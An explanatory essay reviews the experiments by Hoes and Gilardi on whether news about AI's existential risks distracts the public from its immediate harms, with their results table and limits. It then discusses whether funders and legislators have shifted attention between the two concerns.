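In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments to test the claim about public concern. They recruited 10,800 people in 2024, each for only one experiment: 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

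The researchers assigned each participant to one of four main groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate dangers, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened.

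The frightening headlines increased participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed in the group that read about existential risk.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
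|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
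| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few are likely to fall below 0.05 by chance.

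Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only clear one. The exception, a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after adjustment. It matters because it is the largest change in the table and is in the direction the critics predicted. But it did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement about immediate harms, rather than only one as in the second. The third experiment's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distracting effect on this rating therefore looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

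The article's title is a little too strong. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. They also found that participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for years. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and may not be typical of the public, although the researchers balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Participants could also rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, so the ratings don't show which they would put first if they had to choose, as a minister with time for only one bill does.

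Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, said the study was a good opportunity to admit he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his comments and argues that learning about one danger of a technology usually makes people more worried about its other dangers. The rise in the first experiment fits this idea, but the later results are too uncertain to confirm it.

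### Funding and legislators' attention

Ministers, foundations and companies could neglect present harms even if the public went on worrying about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which it says leave open what happens to funding, expertise, political agendas and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

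Narayanan similarly distinguishes individual opinions from the coalitions that lobby governments. He thinks the evidence is against distraction among the coalitions too, because campaigners on safety and on ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts despite being unwilling to work together. His main example is President Biden's executive order on AI from October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and also dealt with discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so both camps lost their gains.

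The Bletchley summit, which left bias to other forums, is the clearest example supporting the claim that concern with extreme risks crowds out work on present harms. But one meeting's agenda doesn't show that governments gave bias less attention overall. The British and American institutes later narrowed their work in the name of national security, which is a different concern from extinction.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems but not its duties for general-purpose models. This could also look like crowding out, but the dates alone don't show why legislators delayed the rules.

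There are records of individual grants and pledges, but no good comparison of funding over time. In November 2023, a year after the collapse of FTX, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms, without saying by when. Neither this pledge nor the FTX grants show whether money moved from one cause to the other. The cuts to "trust and safety" teams that Lazar and Nelson described come closer to evidence of a transfer, but technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time and might have cut those teams anyway.

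A useful study would follow the same funders over several years and check whether those that increased spending on extreme risks cut spending on present harms. It could make the same comparison for legislators, using hearings and bills. Critics say that extreme risks take money and political attention away from present harms, and defenders deny it, but neither side will have good evidence until somebody does this work.
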